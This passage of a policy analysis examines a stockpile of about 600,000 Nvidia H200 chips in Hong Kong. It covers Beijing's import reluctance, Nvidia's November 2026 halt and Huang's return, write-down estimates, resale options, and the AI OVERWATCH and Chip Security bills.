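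The size of the stockpile matters less for military use than for competition between AI companies. A military laboratory can do a great deal with a few hundred chips, and the unofficial market can supply that many, so keeping 600,000 H200s out of China would not stop it. Licensing the chips only to civilian companies would not keep the armed forces from using the resulting models either. After a company trains a model for ordinary customers, the military can run a copy on other hardware, and many Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download.

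Military use is therefore a better argument against strengthening Chinese AI in general than against selling to any particular buyer. Critics who focus on the Pentagon's list of companies linked to the Chinese military have a fair complaint about licensing, but barring those companies from buying the chips would not solve the problem Pottinger described.

### What Beijing's refusal shows

Both sides have cited Beijing's reluctance as evidence. Supporters of the sales can argue that Beijing would not block the chip if it posed no threat to Huawei. The reluctance is good evidence of what Beijing fears, but its officials may be wrong about the danger, and Huawei's current memory shortage suggests that any harm is some years away.

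It is much harder to argue that China does not need the chips. Suppliers asked BIS for permission to send 3.4 million to Chinese buyers, sellers in China are asking three times last year's price for an H200 server, and Beijing relaxed its limits in July and August to ease a shortage. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a debate in China between those who want to buy and those who want self-reliance, and reports that the Chinese financial press acknowledges that heavy training work still favours the H100 and H200.

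The 3.4 million requests probably overstate demand, so the orders from December 2025 are somewhat better evidence. Two million chips at $27,000 each would cost $54 billion, and even half that would be a large commitment to an older chip. One reason for such demand, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, is that Chinese developers prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

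McGuire explained Beijing's earlier refusal of the H20 differently, calling it "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips. Beijing's treatment of the H200 counts against this, because Washington offered a chip with about six times the H20's performance and Beijing still held back most of the supply. Beijing could be waiting for Blackwell, but a government seeking better chips would have little reason to refuse the better ones it had already been offered.

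The companies and the government can both be acting sensibly. ByteDance wants to train a competitive model this year and would bear little of the harm if China still depended on American suppliers in 2030. Beijing has to consider that harm, and it has been willing to forgo up to a fifth more computing power to reduce it. Its quota of perhaps 200,000 chips suggests it was unwilling to give up all of that extra power.

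Beijing's refusal also doesn't settle whether Washington should sell the chips. A sale can help China's AI companies while hurting its chipmakers, and the refusal shows only that Beijing cares more about the chipmakers.

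## Nvidia's halt to shipments and what can happen to the stockpile

Beijing's approval would no longer be enough to release any chips that Nvidia still owns. On 17 November 2026, twelve days after Reuters reported the stockpile, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that "we are no longer shipping licensed Hopper data centre products to China". The H200 is a Hopper chip. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that Nvidia had no current plans for further shipments and included none in its sales forecast. Kress did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent.

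The forecast is weaker evidence that Nvidia has given up on these sales than its statement that shipments had stopped. Kress had also left Chinese H200 sales out of the forecast in May, and Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of Hopper products to China in the October quarter. The new forecast, which runs to the end of January 2027, is for revenue of $130 billion, give or take 3 per cent, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). That margin is $3.9 billion either way, so Nvidia could repeat the October quarter's Hopper sales to China and still stay within the forecast range.

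### Why Nvidia may have stopped

The simplest explanation for the halt is that Hong Kong already had plenty of H200s. If Nvidia sold 60,000 to 120,000 in the October quarter, 600,000 would last five to ten more quarters at the same pace. Sending more from the United States would have meant paying more duty on chips Nvidia had no immediate way to sell. But this doesn't explain why Nvidia expected no revenue from the chips already there. Kress may have had no sign that Beijing would approve another batch before February.

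Nvidia's new leaders may also have wanted less exposure to China. Jensen Huang had resigned six days earlier, after press reports about his personal conduct, including a relationship with a person suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang disputes that the person is a Chinese agent. Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2026), the official notice to investors, dates his resignation and Kress's appointment to 11 November. Caixin described the new management as clearly more cautious about China. The new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle.

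Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) also connects the halt to the US export rule released the day before. That rule probably mattered less, because it targets chips rented abroad and left H200 licensing unchanged. Nvidia still had US permission to sell the chips to China when it halted shipments.

### Huang's return

On the day Kress spoke, Nvidia announced a board committee to oversee national security policy, export controls and trade risk. Suzanne Nora Johnson chairs it, and the other members are Stephen Neal and John Dabiri. The company's export compliance staff now report directly to the committee as well as to the chief executive. Nvidia did not say in the announcement that the committee can approve or veto individual sales.

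The board reinstated Huang on 23 November. Nvidia said the vote was unanimous and that input from senior US officials had convinced the board that his return posed no national security risk. An investigation by independent directors continues, and the company is looking for its first chief compliance officer. The announcement does not mention China shipments, so it does not confirm or lift the halt.

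Huang has more reason than Kress to restart the sales. He lobbied for months to get them allowed, and in April he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". But his own board is investigating him, and quickly resuming sales to China would invite more questions. On 3 December he told a Senate hearing that he now believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled, as PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company, according to Newsweek.

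### What the halt means for chips already in Hong Kong

Kress's wording leaves open whether "shipping to China" includes moving a chip from a Hong Kong warehouse to Shenzhen. But Nvidia would record a sale if it delivered a chip it owned to a customer, and her forecast includes no such sales. The halt therefore appears to cover Nvidia's own stock in Hong Kong as well as new exports from the United States.

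It probably covers deliveries within Hong Kong too, since a chip sold there also counts as a "licensed" product going to China.

The forecast does not cover chips that Nvidia has already sold. A distributor that bought H200s in September could deliver them in December without any new revenue for Nvidia, so what happens to the stockpile depends on who owns the chips.

| Owner | What the halt changes | What a delivery to the mainland would need |
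|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Nvidia has to resume sales first | A buyer with both governments' approval |
| Distributor or server maker | Nothing, for chips it already has | A US licence that covers the sale, and import approval |
| Chinese company | Nothing, for chips it already has | Import approval, and new US permission if the user or use changes |

Nvidia's sales figures suggest it still owned at least three-quarters of the stockpile in late October. If so, the halt blocks most of the chips, and only a minority could still move without a decision by Nvidia.

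Chinese companies that own their H200s would still depend on Nvidia to replace chips that fail, as some do in any large cluster. A replacement sent from abroad is another shipment that needs a licence, and Kress did not say whether the halt applies to replacements.

### Has Nvidia already counted the chips as a loss?

When a company expects to sell goods in its inventory for less than they cost, it has to write down the difference, which reduces its profit for that quarter.

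Nvidia does not appear to have published a cost for its H200 stock, but its profit margin allows a rough estimate. In the October quarter the company kept 74.8 per cent of its revenue after the cost of the goods sold, as NVIDIA reported. If the same margin applied to H200s at the reported order price of about $27,000, each chip would have cost about $6,800:

$27,000 × (1 − 0.748) ≈ $6,800

600,000 × $6,800 ≈ $4.1 billion

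Import duty normally counts as part of the cost of goods. If Nvidia paid 25 per cent on a declared value of $27,000, that would add $6,750 per chip and bring the total to about $8.1 billion. A lower declared value would put the total between the figure without duty and $8.1 billion.

Writing down the whole stockpile in the October quarter would have meant a charge of $4.1 billion, cutting Nvidia's margin by about 3.5 percentage points of that quarter's revenue. The margin fell by only 0.2 points, from 75.0 to 74.8 per cent. Unless something else raised it by a similar amount, Nvidia had not written off the stockpile by 25 October. Either it still expected to recover its costs, or other companies owned more of the chips than its sales figures suggest.

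The current quarter's forecast is harder to interpret. Nvidia expects a margin of 71 to 72 per cent, according to secwatch.observer, which is about 3.3 points lower than in the October quarter. On revenue of $130 billion, that drop would be worth $4.3 billion, close to the stockpile's estimated cost. The match is probably a coincidence. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that rising costs had led the company to revise its pricing strategy, and higher costs could explain the whole drop.

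Even a complete write-off would do Nvidia little harm. The company made an operating profit of $77.5 billion in the October quarter, or about $850 million a day. At that rate, it would earn back a write-off of $4.1 billion in five days and one of $8.1 billion in ten.

Nvidia's orders with its suppliers are much larger, but they are little help in understanding the H200. Nvidia's *Q2FY27 CFO Commentary* (2026) lists $279 billion of future commitments for supply and manufacturing capacity at the end of July, and the total had since risen to $390 billion. The stockpiled chips are already made, so their cost belongs in someone's inventory rather than in these commitments. The increase mainly reflects spending on newer products.

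### What happened to the H20

Nvidia faced a similar problem in spring 2025, when Washington began requiring a licence for the H20. The company took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and for materials it had agreed to buy. Game Industry Library (2025), which summarises a later filing, puts Nvidia's inventory provisions at $3.6 billion for the first nine months of that financial year, up from $876 million a year earlier. The summary doesn't name the chip, but the H20 probably accounts for most of the increase.

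Nvidia later sold some of those chips elsewhere. In the quarter to July 2025 it sold no H20s to China but released $180 million of H20 inventory that it had previously written down, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Nvidia (2025) attributed the release to about $650 million of sales to a customer outside China. Nvidia could likewise record the H200s in Hong Kong as worthless, keep them and still sell them if a buyer appeared.

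### Ways out of the warehouse

Each possible outcome for the stockpile depends on different people.

| Outcome | Who has to act | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk approval for the mainland | Beijing and Nvidia, and BIS if the buyers change | Beijing's wish to protect Chinese chipmakers |
| More small batches | The same, on a smaller scale | The chips would age faster than they arrived |
| Use in Hong Kong | Nvidia and data-centre operators | Room for only 5 to 14 per cent of the chips |
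| Resale to other countries | The owner and a foreign buyer | Competition from newer chips |
| Write-off | The owner | None, apart from the loss |

Bulk approval would be the best outcome for the owner, but it now requires Beijing and Nvidia to change course at about the same time. The NDRC would also have to choose buyers that BIS had licensed, or BIS would have to approve new ones.

An agreement between Trump and Xi Jinping could bring this about. According to AsiaOne, Trump first allowed H200 sales after a summit with Xi in 2025. Their November 2026 meeting was an obvious occasion to discuss the chips again, but Nvidia did not mention an agreement when it announced Huang's return.

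Delivering chips in small batches is the only method that has worked so far, but it is far too slow to clear the stockpile. If 30,000 to 50,000 chips reached Chinese internet companies in the 114 days between Kessler's testimony and the Reuters report, that is 8,000 to 13,000 a month. At that rate, clearing all 600,000 would take about four to six years. By then, even the companies that wanted H200s in 2026 would presumably want newer chips.

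Using the chips in Hong Kong would not require import approval, but Nvidia would still have to resume sales. Even then, at least 500,000 chips would stay in storage because the city has too little vacant data-centre space.

Resale outside China is the only way to clear the stockpile without depending on Beijing. A company in Japan or Germany generally needs no US licence to buy H200s if it has no Chinese parent, although the licence under which a chip reached Hong Kong may restrict where it goes next. Sales to Malaysia or Singapore would need a licence under the November rule. American buyers could also buy the chips, and those with large new data centres are exempt from the import duty. The market is big enough to absorb the whole stockpile, which equals less than ten days of Nvidia's output, measured by computing power.

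The owner would have to offer a large discount to sell the H200s to foreign buyers, who can buy Nvidia's newer chips instead. The newer chips do more work with the same electricity and floor space, so a data centre with a fixed power supply will usually earn more by filling its racks with them. The owner also could not get back the duty already paid in the United States.

### How fast the chips lose value

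Nvidia's customers are already moving to chips two generations newer than the H200. Shilov reports that Vera Rubin, the platform built around the Rubin chip, brought in $20 billion in its first quarter on sale. That is more than the H200 stockpile would sell for at $27,000 a chip.

Suppose a Rubin chip sells for $50,000, a round number chosen for illustration. A buyer who cares only about arithmetic would pay for an H200 in proportion to its speed:

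16-bit: $50,000 × 990 ÷ 4,000 ≈ $12,400

8-bit: $50,000 × 1,979 ÷ 17,500 ≈ $5,700

A price of $12,400 would cover the estimated manufacturing cost of $6,800, but not the full duty as well. At $5,700 the owner would lose money even without the duty. The true price could be higher, because the H200s are available now and buyers may have to wait for a Rubin, or lower, because an H200 uses more electricity than a Rubin for the same work.

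Age alone makes waiting expensive. If a chip bought for $27,000 loses its value evenly over five years, the stockpile loses about $270 million a month:

600,000 × $27,000 ÷ 60 months = $270 million

In mainland China, by contrast, unofficial H200 prices have risen because the chips' scarcity has mattered more than their age. The same chip can therefore sell for more there than elsewhere, which gives the owner a reason to keep waiting for Beijing's approval. Waiting is risky, though, because Huawei's Ascend 960DT and Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards are both due in early 2027. If either arrives in large numbers, the Chinese premium will shrink while the price elsewhere keeps falling.

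The most likely outcome is that Beijing admits some more small batches, if Nvidia resumes sales, and the owner sells part of the rest abroad once it loses hope of a bulk approval. The owner would write down the chips if their expected price fell below cost. On the estimates above, that price is still some way above cost if the owner paid little duty, but much closer to it if the owner paid duty on the full price.

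### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Congress could close the licensed route altogether. Brian Mast, the chairman who published the licence records, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025, less than two weeks after Trump announced the H200 sales. The bill would treat advanced chips much like weapons, requiring the administration to notify Congress before licensing their export to China and a few other countries. Lawmakers would then have 30 days to block the sale by passing a joint resolution. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026.

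Congress would struggle to block a sale, because the president can veto a joint resolution and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Congress has had a similar power over arms sales for decades and has never used it to stop one. The notice might have more effect, because lawmakers would learn about a licence before the chips left rather than months afterwards.

Review of new licences would also come too late for most of the stockpile, since the chips have already left the United States. The review would matter if a chip needed new permission, for example because Beijing had approved a different buyer. The bill as Mast introduced it would also have cancelled existing licences until the administration gave Congress a strategy for chip exports. Cancelling those licences could keep chips in Hong Kong even if Beijing agreed to admit them.

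### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act deals with smuggling. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced it in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a companion bill in the House. Within six months of its passage, exporters would have to equip advanced chips with a way to verify their location. They would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted or tampered with.

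One way to verify a chip's location is to have a trusted server send it a message and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. This could expose a chip that was supposed to be in Malaysia but was running in Beijing.

Checking a chip's location by timing network signals would work poorly for the H200s in Hong Kong. Shenzhen is only about 30 kilometres from the city's centre, which adds 0.3 milliseconds to the round trip, a difference that ordinary network delays can easily hide. The test also needs the chip to be switched on and connected, so it cannot locate one in a box.

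The bill could still affect the stockpile by making Beijing more suspicious. China's internet regulator already raised the tracking proposals when it summoned Nvidia over the H20. If Congress required tracking features, Chinese officials who already distrust Nvidia's hardware would have a stronger argument for refusing later shipments. The 600,000 chips were made before any such requirement, which might make them more acceptable than new ones.

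Huang's testimony that he believes smuggling is taking place helps the bill's supporters. Nvidia can still argue that location checks are ineffective or create security risks, but it will find it harder to argue that smuggling is not a problem.

### What the new Congress could do

Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Before then, supporters could try to add them to a larger bill, such as the annual defence bill. Congress tried this in 2025 with the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips, but negotiators left it out of the final text. If the current bills lapse, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress.

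Democrats will control both houses from January. This may help the bills, because two critics of the H200 licences, Gregory Meeks and Elizabeth Warren, are in line to chair the House and Senate committees responsible for export controls. The 42 to 2 vote shows that many Republicans also want more say over chip sales.

Trump remains the main obstacle to either bill becoming law. He created the H200 policy and could veto a bill that restricted it, although a veto would be harder if the measure were part of a defence bill he wanted. The committees can hold hearings and subpoena records without his signature. They could ask Huang who owns the chips in Hong Kong and whether Nvidia intends to deliver them, and they could demand the licences that allowed the chips to go there.
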